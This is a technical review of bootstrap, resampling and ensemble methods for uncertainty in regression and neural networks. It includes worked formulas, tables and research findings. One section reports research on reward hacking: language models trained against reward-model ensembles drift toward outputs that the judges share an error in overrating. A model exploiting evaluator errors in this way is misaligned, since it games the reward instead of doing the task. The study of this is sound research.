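El Karoui and Purdom studied only models with fewer coefficients than examples. *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression* (Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to models with more coefficients than examples. It covers ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on the size of the coefficients, on data with normally distributed inputs and noise as large as the signal. Its formulas become exact as the numbers of examples and inputs grow in a fixed ratio, and they closely matched simulations with 200 inputs.

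The table applies their formulas to a case with twice as many coefficients as examples. A penalty of 0.01 is so small that the model fits the training data almost exactly, while a penalty of 1 gives the best predictions. The coverage columns assume normal errors and no bias, so they reflect only the width of the intervals.

| Penalty | Pairs bootstrap: share of true variance | Coverage | Residual bootstrap: share of true variance | Coverage |
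|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 68% | 0.001 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 80% | 0.56 | 86% |

With almost no penalty, the residual bootstrap gives an interval of almost zero width, and Clarté and colleagues write that it "fatally underestimates the true level of noise". The best penalty corrects much of this because it keeps the model from fitting the noise. Both intervals are still too narrow, and the coverage figures don't include the bias that the penalty adds.

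The pairs bootstrap, which was much too wide at $p = n/2$, is much too narrow at $p = 2n$. It captures even less of the variance than the 0.58 of the idealized average. With far more inputs than examples, the examples barely overlap, and each one adds its own piece to the fitted function. Leaving an example out deletes its piece, whereas an average would rescale the remaining ones to fill the gap. For an estimator that is purely a sum of such pieces, the spread across resamples is

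$$0.632 \times 0.368 = 0.23$$

of the true variance. Ridge regression with a small penalty and $p = 2n$ lies close to this extreme. The jackknife factor of 1.72 would raise its share only from 0.26 to 0.44.

Whether a pairs bootstrap over neural networks gives intervals that are too wide or too narrow may therefore depend on how far the network is from the point where it can just fit its data. Near that point, test error often peaks and then falls again as the model grows, a pattern called double descent. Clarté and colleagues found the same peak in both the true variance and the bootstrap estimates when they used a small penalty. A network has no clear-cut count of coefficients to compare with $n$, so an analyst can't simply look up which side of that point it is on.

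The pairs bootstrap estimates variance accurately when $n/d$, the number of examples per input, is large. The error in its variance estimate shrinks as $1/(n/d)^3$, faster than for the jackknife. Its estimate of bias doesn't improve in the same way. The true squared bias of ridge regression falls as $1/(n/d)^2$, but the bootstrap's estimate of it falls as $1/(n/d)^4$. With ten times as many examples per input, the true squared bias becomes 100 times smaller and the estimate 10,000 times smaller, so the bootstrap misses almost all of the bias, as in the curve-fitting examples above.

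Pairs resampling can add a bias of its own, as *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) shows for ridge regression with a single coefficient. The average estimate is $\frac{s}{s+\lambda}$ times the true coefficient, where $s$ is the mean square of the input. In a resample, $s$ varies around its original value. The fraction rises more slowly as $s$ grows, so low values of $s$ reduce it more than high values increase it. As a result, the resampled estimates on average shrink too far towards zero.

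Later work hasn't produced a general fix. Liang and Ma (2026), in *Diffusion Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Linear Models*, train a generative model on the data and draw new examples from it, which avoids duplicates. They prove that the variance estimate converges to the right value if the generative model is accurate enough. Their counterexamples show that a model can be close to the true distribution, by one standard measure, and still give the wrong variance. The method improved variance estimates in their experiments, but the theory is for linear models.

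Theory for networks is even less developed. *Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves* (2026) develops confidence intervals for simplified networks whose hidden weights stay at their random starting values and whose output weights are fitted with a ridge penalty. Its theory doesn't cover the bootstrap, which appears only in simulations.

### Do the missing examples explain the poor results?

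Averaging models over bootstrap resamples improves predictions in many other fields, but often not with deep networks. An obvious possible explanation is that each resample leaves out about 37% of the training examples. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) tested this in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?* and found that bootstrapped ensembles gave no benefit over simpler baselines, even after adjusting for the share of distinct examples. They questioned whether resampling data is a useful source of uncertainty in deep learning.

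Hauptvogel and Igel (2024) got a similar result in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*. On four classification datasets, training each network on its own resample made the ensemble's predictions worse. They describe a trade-off in which resampling makes the networks differ more but leaves each one with less to learn from.

Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, object that Nixon and colleagues used small ensembles, chose problems with little noise, and judged predictions for one input at a time. They start with linear regression, where a deep ensemble has no spread because every seed leads to the same solution. They compare this with an ensemble in which each model trains on outcomes with fresh noise added and is pulled towards its own random prior guess. With the right settings, the spread of these models matches the exact Bayesian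 posterior.

Dwaracherla and colleagues prove that, without the added noise, a correctly centered ensemble can't match the posterior if the signal-to-noise ratio is high in some directions and low in others. In their experiments with networks, bootstrapping also helped when this ratio varied a lot across inputs. It didn't help significantly when the ratio was uniform and they had tuned the random pull.

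The linear analysis is a fair defense of perturbing data, but it does not solve the interpolation problem. It assumes the modeler knows the noise variance at every input and adds noise of that size. A residual bootstrap has to estimate the noise from fitted errors, which are zero in an interpolating network.

None of these experiments settles whether the intervals cover the truth. They show that resampling makes a network less accurate and that the ensemble fails to improve predictions, but an ensemble could predict worse than its rivals and still have the right spread for a confidence interval.

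### Weights that keep every example

Another response to the missing examples is to give every example a random positive weight, as Jain and Bates did. In this method, called the Bayesian bootstrap, the analyst draws a number for each example from an exponential distribution with mean 1, divides the numbers by their average, and trains the network on the weighted error

$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\bigl(y_i - \hat f(x_i)\bigr)^2.$$

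These weights follow a Dirichlet distribution when divided by $n$, so people often call them Dirichlet weights. NeuBoots, the fast approximation in Madrid Padilla's comparison, draws its weights from the same family.

For an interpolating network, however, keeping every example removes the variation the weights were supposed to create. A network that fits every outcome exactly has zero weighted error, the minimum, whatever the positive weights are. In the wide-network theory with a constant kernel, training from a given start leads to the same interpolating function for every choice of weights, so the ensemble's spread comes entirely from the seeds.

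Wu and Williamson (2024), in *Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation*, make this argument for classifiers. A classifier's usual training loss never quite reaches zero, so the network's weights keep growing. Under certain conditions, the network approaches the solution that separates the classes by the widest margin, and bounded weights on the examples don't change that solution. From this they derive that the weighted bootstrap and deep ensembles can produce the same networks.

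The result assumes that the network can separate the classes perfectly, that regularization is very weak, and that the weights are not too uneven. It also describes the limit of indefinitely long training, whereas real training stops at some point. In the experiments, though, the two kinds of ensemble performed almost equally well. Wu and Williamson cite Nixon and colleagues as blaming the bootstrap's poor results on the examples missing from each resample, but Nixon and colleagues had tested that explanation and found it insufficient.

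Random forests behave the same way. Their trees often split the data until they fit the training examples almost perfectly. *Improving the Predictive Performance of Bootstrap Aggregating by Dirichlet Resampling* (2026) reports that, in large samples, a forest with these weights is almost indistinguishable from a forest without any bootstrapping. Lowering the concentration parameter of the Dirichlet distribution can make the weights more uneven, so that a few examples dominate each tree and the trees differ more.

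When a network fits its training data exactly, ordinary resampling therefore produces data variation mainly by dropping examples, which also makes each network less accurate. Dirichlet weights avoid this loss of accuracy but lose most of the variation. This fits the CIFAR-10 measurements above, in which ordinary resampling produced about twice as much data variation, relative to seed variation, as Dirichlet weights did. The weights may still have had some effect there because those networks trained for only 15 passes over the data.

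Wu and Williamson conclude that an ensemble needs plausible new examples, because reweighting the old ones assumes that future data will only repeat them. Their method, MixupMP, adds artificial training images, each made by blending two real images and their labels. The networks' predictions become less certain in the gaps between the training images, and on several image datasets the method gave better predictions and uncertainty estimates than deep ensembles. The amount of added uncertainty depends on the ratio of blended to real examples, which the analyst chooses. The method does not tie that ratio to how much the predictions would vary across fresh datasets, so it does not guarantee coverage.

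## Does disagreement among the networks show how large the error is?

The intervals in the preceding sections mostly take their width from how much the retrained networks disagree. An analyst can compute this disagreement without knowing the truth, even at inputs with no recorded outcome, but it can't reveal errors that the networks share.

### An exact relation between spread and error

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out how the two are related. Let $g_1,\dots,g_M$ be the predictions of $M$ networks at some input, $\bar g$ their average, and $f$ the true value there. Each network's error is the error of the average plus the network's own deviation from the average:

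$$g_m - f = (\bar g - f) + (g_m - \bar g).$$

Now square both sides and average over the networks. The cross term is $2(\bar g - f)$ times the average of the deviations $g_m - \bar g$, which is zero. Rearranging gives

$$(\bar g - f)^2 = \frac1M\sum_m (g_m - f)^2 \;-\; \frac1M\sum_m (g_m-\bar g)^2.$$

The ensemble's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their spread, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. This ambiguity decomposition holds for any networks, however they were trained.

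Suppose three networks predict 9, 10 and 11, and the truth is 14. Their squared errors are 25, 16 and 9, which average 16.67. The ensemble predicts their mean, 10, and the spread is the average squared distance from that mean, $(1+0+1)/3 = 0.67$. The ensemble's squared error is therefore $16.67 - 0.67 = 16$. If the truth is 10 instead, the spread is still 0.67 but the ensemble's error is zero, so the three predictions alone can't show how large the error is.

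The formula subtracts the spread from the members' average squared error, so among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the one with the most spread has the most accurate average. That makes spread an odd choice for an error bar. The spread sets a minimum for the members' average squared error, because the squared error of the ensemble's average can't be negative. Networks that predict 4, 10 and 16 have a spread of 24, so their own squared errors must average at least 24, although their mean may be exactly right. As Krogh and Vedelsby point out, a small spread doesn't guarantee a small error. Strongly biased networks learn very similar functions, so they agree even at inputs outside the training set.

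For interchangeable members, *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), a paper on groups of forecasting agents, gives the averaged form of the identity:

$$\text{mean squared error of the average} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance of one member} - \text{diversity}.$$

Diversity is the expected spread. It can offset the variance but never the squared bias.

With squared error, the identity also requires combining the networks' predictions by their arithmetic mean, as *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) notes. For example, if the networks predict 9, 10 and 14 and the truth is 12, their average squared error is 5.67 and their spread is 4.67. The difference of 1 equals the squared error of the mean, 11, but not that of the median, 10, which is 4.

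### How correlated errors hide

Now suppose that each network's error has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two networks' errors have correlation $\rho$. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the expected values for panels of AI judges, and the same algebra applies to any ensemble:

$$\text{squared error of the average} = \sigma^2\left(\frac1M + \frac{M-1}{M}\rho\right), \qquad \text{spread} = \sigma^2\,\frac{M-1}{M}(1-\rho).$$

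The average's squared error and the spread among the networks always add up to $\sigma^2$. The correlation $\rho$ and the number of networks determine how much of the total is error and how much is spread. In a large ensemble, the squared error approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ and the spread approaches $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.8, the squared error is four times the spread, so a standard deviation computed from the spread is half of what it should be.

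| Correlation of errors | Squared error ÷ spread, large ensemble | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 95% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 35% |

The coverage column assumes normal errors and an interval of 1.96 standard deviations of the spread on either side of the average.

A bootstrap that works perfectly belongs in the 0.5 row. Every resampled network inherits the error due to the original dataset, and resampling adds a new error of about the same size to each one. If there is no bias or training-run variance, half of each network's error variance is shared and half is its own, so the spread among the networks can be used to estimate the size of the error they share. Any additional shared error raises the correlation above 0.5 without adding to the spread.

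Training more networks can't reveal the error they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding any amount $h$ to the true value and subtracting $h$ from every network's error. This changes the shared error but leaves the predictions, and any statistic computed from them, the same. An analyst therefore needs outside information, such as measured outcomes, to estimate the shared error.

Noise in a measured outcome adds the same error to every network, so it looks exactly like a shared error. If the noise has variance $\tau^2$, the apparent squared error of the networks' average rises by $\tau^2$ while their spread stays the same. With two independent measurements of the same truth, the analyst can cancel the noise by computing the errors against each measurement and taking the covariance between the two sets. In Afrin and Shihab's simulation, this estimate stayed within 0.002 of the correct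 0.625 at every noise level.

### What retrained copies have in common

Retrained networks usually have the same architecture, penalty and training time, so they lose the same detail of the true function (see the section on bias), and their disagreement doesn't show that loss. The same problem arises when no setting of the weights can reproduce the true function. Machine-learned interatomic potentials, for example, are trained on quantum-mechanical calculations to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, cite a test by Perez and colleagues of a large pretrained potential on defects in tungsten, in which an ensemble's disagreement reflected variance but not the error due to the model's form.

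An ensemble can represent the errors that the chosen model form can't avoid, which ordinary retraining leaves out. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025), the range from the lowest to the highest prediction of 500 models sampled this way missed the reference energies in only 2.1% of cases and the forces in 3.3%.

Copies also share every setting that the analyst chose once on the original data, such as the number of layers or the learning rate. Efron (2014), in *Estimation and Accuracy After Model Selection*, writes that classical assessments of accuracy ignore such choices. In one of his examples, he uses the data to choose the degree of a polynomial regression. His bootstrap repeats this choice in every resample and averages the resulting estimates, because a single estimate jumps whenever the choice changes.

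Choosing a network design only once can make the interval too narrow. Suppose two designs do almost equally well on validation data but predict 10 and 13 at some input, and retrained copies of each vary around its prediction with a standard deviation of 0.5. The analyst picks the design that predicts 10. If 30% of the resamples would have favored the other design, repeating the choice on each resample gives a variance of $0.25 + 0.3 \times 0.7 \times 3^2 = 2.14$, or a standard deviation of 1.46. The original interval is therefore about a third as wide as one that accounts for the choice. With 20 candidate settings and 100 resamples, repeating the choice takes 2,000 training runs instead of 100. It also doesn't remove the bias that tuning for accuracy allows.

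Many networks start from pretrained weights, and copies that start from the same weights share any errors from pretraining. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score a language model's responses. For each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into a reward model five times, again with different seeds.

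The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. Eisenstein and colleagues then used one reward model to select the best of several responses and the others to score that response. Models with the same pretraining as the first scored it much higher than models with different pretraining did, because the shared pretrained weights had given them some of the same errors.

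Errors in the data also affect every network. If an instrument reads 2 units too high over some range of inputs, every resample contains those readings and every network learns them. Interatomic potentials learn from approximate calculations, so networks trained on one type of calculation repeat its errors. *Errors that matter* (2026) presents an ensemble trained on several types of calculation and calibrated against experiments on simple materials and molecules. The ensemble's spread also helped in judging predictions about the density and structure of liquids, which were not used in the calibration.

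Clustered data cause a different problem, because resampling single examples assumes that they are independent. Suppose the examples come in groups of ten, and any two errors within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of an average is then $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$ times what it would be for independent examples. A bootstrap that resamples single examples leaves out this factor, so its 95% interval for the average covers the truth about 60% of the time. Resampling whole groups avoids this if the analyst knows what the groups are.

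In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained 100 networks on resamples of 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms. The bootstrap's spread was often too small, especially for forces, and they suspect clustering in the data. They resampled whole arrangements because the forces within one are correlated. But many arrangements were snapshots from the same simulation, so dropping one often left a near-duplicate in the training set.

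Copies can also agree at inputs unlike anything in the training data, where nothing in the data makes them differ. Kurniawan and colleagues compressed and stretched simulated crystals and compared the predicted energies with quantum-mechanical calculations. As the crystals moved away from the training data, the spread of the copies' predictions rose at first, but more slowly than the error. It then leveled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four types of ensemble they tested, and they saw similar behavior in a different network architecture.

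They considered whether the units in their networks saturate, meaning that a unit's output stops changing once its input is large, which would make the networks insensitive to further changes in the input. But the units were also saturated near the normal crystal spacing, where the predictions were good, so saturation is at best an incomplete explanation.

### Ranking inputs is easier than sizing errors

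If the spread among the networks is half the correct size for every input, an analyst can still rank the inputs correctly from most to least reliable. Shared errors therefore harm rankings less than intervals, as long as they are roughly proportional to the spread. If the ratio is the same for every input, rescaling the spread using held-out data can also correct the interval widths.

Kurniawan and colleagues found this pattern on held-out arrangements that resembled the training data. Of their four ensembles, the bootstrap had the spread that correlated most strongly with error, but that spread was often too small. The spread from Monte Carlo dropout correlated less strongly with error, but its average size was more realistic.

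A ranking is often enough, for instance to decide where to collect more data. In their 1994 paper, Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks on a square wave, starting from a single example. At each step they added the input, out of 800 random ones, on which the networks disagreed most. The ensemble ended up with a clearly lower error than one trained on randomly chosen examples. According to *Bootstrap statistics*, a manual page for Amp, which is software that trains interatomic potentials, wide bootstrap bounds mean that an arrangement of atoms needs a new quantum-mechanical calculation, not that the true value lies inside the bounds.

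Disagreement can even rank the errors poorly. Mehdi and colleagues trained four copies of an interatomic potential on the same data and compared the spread of their predictions with the error on 3.76 million molecules. The Spearman correlation between spread and error was 0.229, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. They also labeled the half of the molecules with the larger spread "unreliable". The labels were right for 57.6% of the molecules, while calling every prediction reliable would have been right for 60%.

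The comparison with 60% makes the spread look worse than it is. Only 40% of the predictions were unreliable, so a rule that flags half of them gets 50% right by chance and at most 90% with a perfect ranking. The spread contained some information, though not much. Mehdi and colleagues' own method, a small classifier that takes the potential's internal features as input, got 71.6% right, but it was trained on molecules whose errors were known.

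Ensembles of different models can do much better. *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.87 between an uncertainty measure from several different potentials and the force errors on a large test set. Models with different designs and training histories share fewer mistakes, which probably helps. But the two correlations are not directly comparable, because the uncertainties in that test ranged over nearly five orders of magnitude, and errors that differ so much are easier to rank. On the same test, the confidence score from a single potential also reached 0.87, although errors at the same confidence level could differ by a factor of 100.

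### What disagreement adds to a single network

A single classifier already expresses doubt by dividing its probability among several classes. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether disagreement among networks adds anything to that. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$. Then the uncertainty of the ensemble's averaged prediction equals the networks' average uncertainty plus the spread among their predictions. If one network gives two classes 90% and 10% and another gives them 50% each, the networks' average uncertainty is 0.34, the spread is 0.08, and the averaged prediction has an uncertainty of 0.42.

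Abe and colleagues trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each with five networks, and tested them on ordinary test images and on unfamiliar ones, which had been altered or collected differently. The networks disagreed more on the unfamiliar images because each one was less certain there. Among images on which the single networks were equally uncertain, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones.

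They also compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network of nearly equal accuracy and, for each image, measured how much each model improved on a single small network. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary test images and 0.76 on a newly collected set. For their error measure, the spread equals how much the ensemble beats its average member. So the spread mostly indicates how much a better model of the same general kind would gain, and gives little information about errors that the larger network would also make.

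Making networks disagree more is not an easy remedy. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) studied nearly 600 ensembles, changing the training objective to reward disagreement. This helped ensembles of small networks but made ensembles of large ones less accurate. Across more than 1,000 further ensembles, the best came from stronger networks that disagreed less. There is also no reason for the extra disagreement to match the size of an error that the networks share.

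Cheaper ensembles can lose nearly all their disagreement. BatchEnsemble stores one weight matrix $W$ for each layer and gives each member $i$ two short vectors, $r_i$ and $s_i$, that rescale its rows and columns:

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. For a layer of 512 by 512 weights, four members need only 1.6% more storage than a single network, compared with 300% more for four separate networks. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, compared it with a deep ensemble of networks trained on CIFAR-10. They measured disagreement by mutual information, as Jain and Bates did.

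| Test images | Accuracy, BatchEnsemble | Disagreement, BatchEnsemble | Disagreement, deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, heavily corrupted | 54.7% | 0.008 | 0.176 |
| House numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes | – | 0.010 | 0.277 |

On the corrupted images, BatchEnsemble was wrong almost half the time, yet its members hardly disagreed. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the members' weights were almost identical. Zamyatin and colleagues caution that the original BatchEnsemble experiments, which had better results, used larger networks and much longer training. But those experiments didn't report disagreement, so they can't show whether larger members differ more.

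### When something searches for the shared error

Reward models are a harder test because training a language model to score well pushes its responses towards whatever the reward models overrate. Ensembles help. In one summarization test, Eisenstein and colleagues found that responses chosen by a single reward model beat the original language model's 85.3% of the time on average. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared pretrained weights and 90% for ensembles whose members had different pretraining.

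Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for errors that remained even in the ensembles with different pretraining. When they trained an assistant for helpfulness, about 50% of its answers became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, and those trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. The reward models agreed in scoring these changes as improvements. The researchers also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from their average, but a penalty for disagreement can't correct an error that the members share.

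Afrin and Shihab analyze how search makes a shared error worse. Suppose a system generates $K$ responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. It tends to keep a response that the judges overrate. If the average score's error has variance $v$ and its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overrating of the winner, apart from any constant offset for the prompt, is at most

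$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}.$$

With 32 responses, this limit is 2.6 standard deviations. An error bar with the right width for a randomly chosen response can therefore be too narrow for the selected one.

They also estimated how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to. If $M$ judges have errors with correlation $\rho$, their average is as accurate as the average of $M/(1+(M-1)\rho)$ independent judges. Their panels of four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, no panel of any size would be equivalent to more than 1.8. The estimate is rough because the reference for "true" quality was another learned model. Noise in that model makes the judges' errors look more correlated than they are, while errors it shares with the judges make them look less correlated.

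In a separate test on 120 math problems with known answers, panels of five judges picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges and overrated their picks less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges clearly picked better answers than the plain average. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proved that, as the number of reward models grows, training a language model against their average approaches the result of training against a perfect reward model, if their errors are unbiased. If the reward models share a bias, adding more only brings the language model closer to what the biased average favors.

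## How can the missing variance be restored with few networks?

Retrained copies share some ordinary sampling error, because the dataset happened to contain some examples and not others. An analyst can estimate the size of this error, though not of a shared bias, by retraining on resampled or simulated data. This takes a lot of compute, since every resample needs another network.

Suppose an analyst trains networks on $R$ resamples and uses the range from the lowest to the highest prediction as the interval. Under ideal conditions, the predictions have no bias, the seed has no effect, and resampling imitates fresh data perfectly. The gap between the truth and the original prediction then behaves like the $R$ gaps between the resampled predictions and the original one. All $R+1$ gaps are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest or the smallest.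 The range misses the truth only if the truth's own gap is at one of the two ends, which has probability $2/(R+1)$. Therefore

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{R-1}{R+1}.$$

An interval from the smallest to the largest resampled estimate has nominal coverage of 67% with five resamples, 82% with ten and 95% with 39. In *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference*, Lam (2022) proposed a bootstrap that can work with as few as one resample.

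### The cheap bootstrap

Lam's alternative measures the typical size of the gaps instead of taking their extremes. If $\hat f^*_r(x)$ is the prediction from resample $r$, let

$$S^2 = \frac1R\sum_{r=1}^R \bigl(\hat f^*_r(x) - \hat f(x)\bigr)^2.$$

The interval is $\hat f(x) \pm t_R\,S$, where $t_R$ is the 97.5% quantile of Student's $t$-distribution with $R$ degrees of freedom. Even one resample gives a usable $S$, because $S$ is computed from the gaps between the resampled predictions and the original prediction. If the gaps were measured from the average of the resampled predictions, a single resample would always give zero.

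With plenty of data, the error of the original prediction is about $\sigma Z_0$ and each gap is about $\sigma Z_r$, where $\sigma$ is unknown and the $Z$'s are standard normal. The $Z$'s are independent because the gaps have nearly the same distribution whichever dataset the analyst happened to draw. Dividing the error by $S$ cancels $\sigma$:

$$\frac{\hat f(x) - f(x)}{S} \approx \frac{Z_0}{\sqrt{\frac1R\sum_r Z_r^2}}.$$

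The right-hand side is by definition a $t$-distributed variable with $R$ degrees of freedom, and the argument does not require $R$ to be large. A small $R$ gives a poor estimate of $\sigma$, but the larger multiplier compensates for this. The last column below, calculated from the $t$-distribution, shows how much wider the interval becomes.

| Resamples | Coverage of the range | Multiplier $t_R$ | Average width ÷ width with unlimited resamples |
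|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 12.71 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 33% | 4.30 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 60% | 2.78 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 82% | 2.23 | 1.1 |
| 39 | 95% | 2.02 | 1.03 |

Suppose the original prediction is 10 and four resamples give 10.4, 9.7, 10.1 and 9.5. Then $S = 0.36$ and the interval runs from 9.0 to 11.0. With only the first resample, the interval would run from 4.9 to 15.1, which is valid but too wide to be of much use.

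*Bootstrap in High Dimension with Low Computation* (2022) extends the result to problems whose dimension grows closely with the size of the dataset. But the method only reduces the number of resamples needed. If the resampled predictions have three times the correct variance, as in El Karoui and Purdom's regressions with half as many coefficients as examples, $S$ is too large regardless of the number of resamples. The method also doesn't solve the problem of duplicate examples. *Cheap Subsampling bootstrap confidence intervals for fast and robust inference in biostatistics* (2025) avoids duplicates by subsampling, but its guarantee is for estimators that become linear in the data as the sample grows, which may not include interpolating networks.

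A small $R$ also makes bias harder to notice in a simulation. If the bias equals one standard deviation and the bootstrap gets the variance right, a 95% interval covers the truth 83% of the time with unlimited resamples, 88% with four and 93% with one. If the bias is two standard deviations, the figures are 48%, 66% and 87%. Coverage is higher with fewer resamples only because the intervals are wider.

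Because $S$ is measured from the original prediction, it also includes any systematic shift between the original network and the retrained ones. In the earlier example, the network recovers 80% of a component of size 1, retraining on simulated outcomes shifts the prediction by −0.16, and the standard deviation is 0.1. With many resamples, $S$ approaches $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.16^2} = 0.19$, and the interval around the original prediction covers the truth 96% of the time instead of 48%. If the network recovers only 20% of the component, the shift is the same size but the bias is 0.8, and coverage is still practically zero.

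The argument for the $t$-distribution fails when the seed matters. The original network's training-run error is part of the error $\hat f - f$ and also enters every gap with the opposite sign, so the error and the gaps are no longer independent. If data variance and training-run variance are equal, the interval around a single network covers the truth about 99% of the time with many resamples. Averaging over several seeds reduces the problem, but the original dataset and every resample then need their own ensembles. With four resamples and five networks per ensemble, that takes 25 training runs. The next two methods deal with the seed using fewer runs.

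### Repeating the end of training

Sluijterman and colleagues estimate the data variance and the training-run variance separately. Their method, Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles, uses the checkpoint restarts described earlier.

1. Train $M$ networks on the original data with different seeds. Save each network's weights, and the state of its optimizer, after 70% of its training.
2. Let each finished network $i$ supply a mean $\hat f_i(x)$ and a noise variance for every training input, and draw new outcomes from the corresponding normal distributions.
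3. Return each network to its checkpoint and repeat the last 30% of training on its new outcomes. Call the resulting prediction $\tilde f_i(x)$.
4. Estimate the two variances, with $\bar f(x)$ the average of the $M$ original predictions:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{data}} = \frac1M\sum_i \bigl(\tilde f_i(x) - \hat f_i(x)\bigr)^2, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{run}} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_i \bigl(\hat f_i(x) - \bar f(x)\bigr)^2.$$

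5. Report the interval

$$\bar f(x) \pm t_{M-1}\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{M}}.$$

With $M = 5$, this takes as much computation as training 6.5 networks. The retrained copies are used only to measure variance, so the prediction is the same as an ordinary deep ensemble's and resampling doesn't reduce its accuracy. But each new prediction requires running ten networks instead of five.

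Restarting is essential to step 3. If each copy trained from scratch with a new seed, the gap $\tilde f_i - \hat f_i$ would contain the training-run errors of both networks. On the Concrete simulation, the gap's variance would be about $6.02 + 2 \times 6.45 = 18.9$, about three times the data variance that the method is meant to isolate.

Sluijterman and colleagues prove that the interval covers $f(x)$ with at least the stated probability under two assumptions. The first is that each network's prediction equals $f(x)$ plus a data error shared by all members and a training error of its own. Both errors are normal, independent and centered on zero. The second is that the gap $\tilde f_i - \hat f_i$ is normal, centered on zero, and has the same variance as the data error.

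The coverage is "at least" the nominal level because the multiplier is larger than necessary. Its $M-1$ degrees of freedom would suit the training-run estimate alone, but the sum of two independent estimates varies less relative to its size. With five networks and the Concrete variances, a nominal 95% interval would have a true coverage of about 97%. With the same variances, an 80% interval should be about 8.3 wide, and the average width in the simulation was 8.7.

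The first assumption rules out bias, and Sluijterman and colleagues acknowledge that a bias common to all members can make coverage very low. Non-normal noise also hurt coverage, but much less. In the coverage tests described earlier, the method's intervals were better than a plain deep ensemble's on seven of the eight datasets, but were still far from perfect on several.

The second assumption depends on the noise that the networks have learned. If they nearly interpolate their training data, the simulated outcomes hardly differ from the fitted values, the restarts change little, and $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{data}}$ falls towards zero. On Concrete, a nominal 95% interval without the data part would cover the truth about 69% of the time. If the networks underfit, the learned noise includes part of their error, and the restarts vary too much. This widens the interval where the networks are biased,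 but the amount of widening need not match the size of the bias.

The theorem also doesn't determine how much of the training to repeat. Sluijterman and colleagues found that repeating 20% to 40% worked well on a variety of datasets, and they recommend using a default value instead of tuning it. They advise against using the intervals when there is little training data, because the assumptions fail. The method is for regression only, since a classifier doesn't output a separate mean and noise variance.

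### Canceling the seed with a second network

Huang and colleagues remove the training-run error itself. Their procedural-noise-correcting predictor uses the wide-network theory described earlier, in which a trained network is the untrained network's function $g$ plus a fixed linear rule applied to what $g$ gets wrong on the training data. If $P$ stands for that rule at input $x$, the trained network predicts

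$$g(x) + P[\,y - g\,].$$

Now train an auxiliary network from the same starting weights and on the same inputs, but with every outcome replaced by the average output of an untrained network. For the usual random starting weights that average is zero, so the auxiliary network predicts $g(x) + P[-g]$. Subtracting one prediction from the other leaves

$$P[\,y\,],$$

which contains no trace of the starting weights. It equals the average of infinitely many networks trained from different seeds, and it takes two training runs.

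When a network is trained on zeros, gradient descent stops at the nearest weights that give zeros at the training inputs, so some of the random starting function remains between those inputs. The main network contains the same remainder, which is why subtracting it helps.

The accuracy tests support the theory quite well. With 16 inputs and 1,024 examples, the mean squared error was 0.00316 for a single network, 0.00191 for an average of two, 0.00120 for an average of five, and 0.00074 for the corrected predictor. If the corrected predictor has no training-run variance, then 0.00242 of the single network's error, about three quarters, came from the seed. Dividing 0.00242 by two and by five and adding back 0.00074 gives 0.00195 and 0.00122, very close to the measured errors for the two averages.

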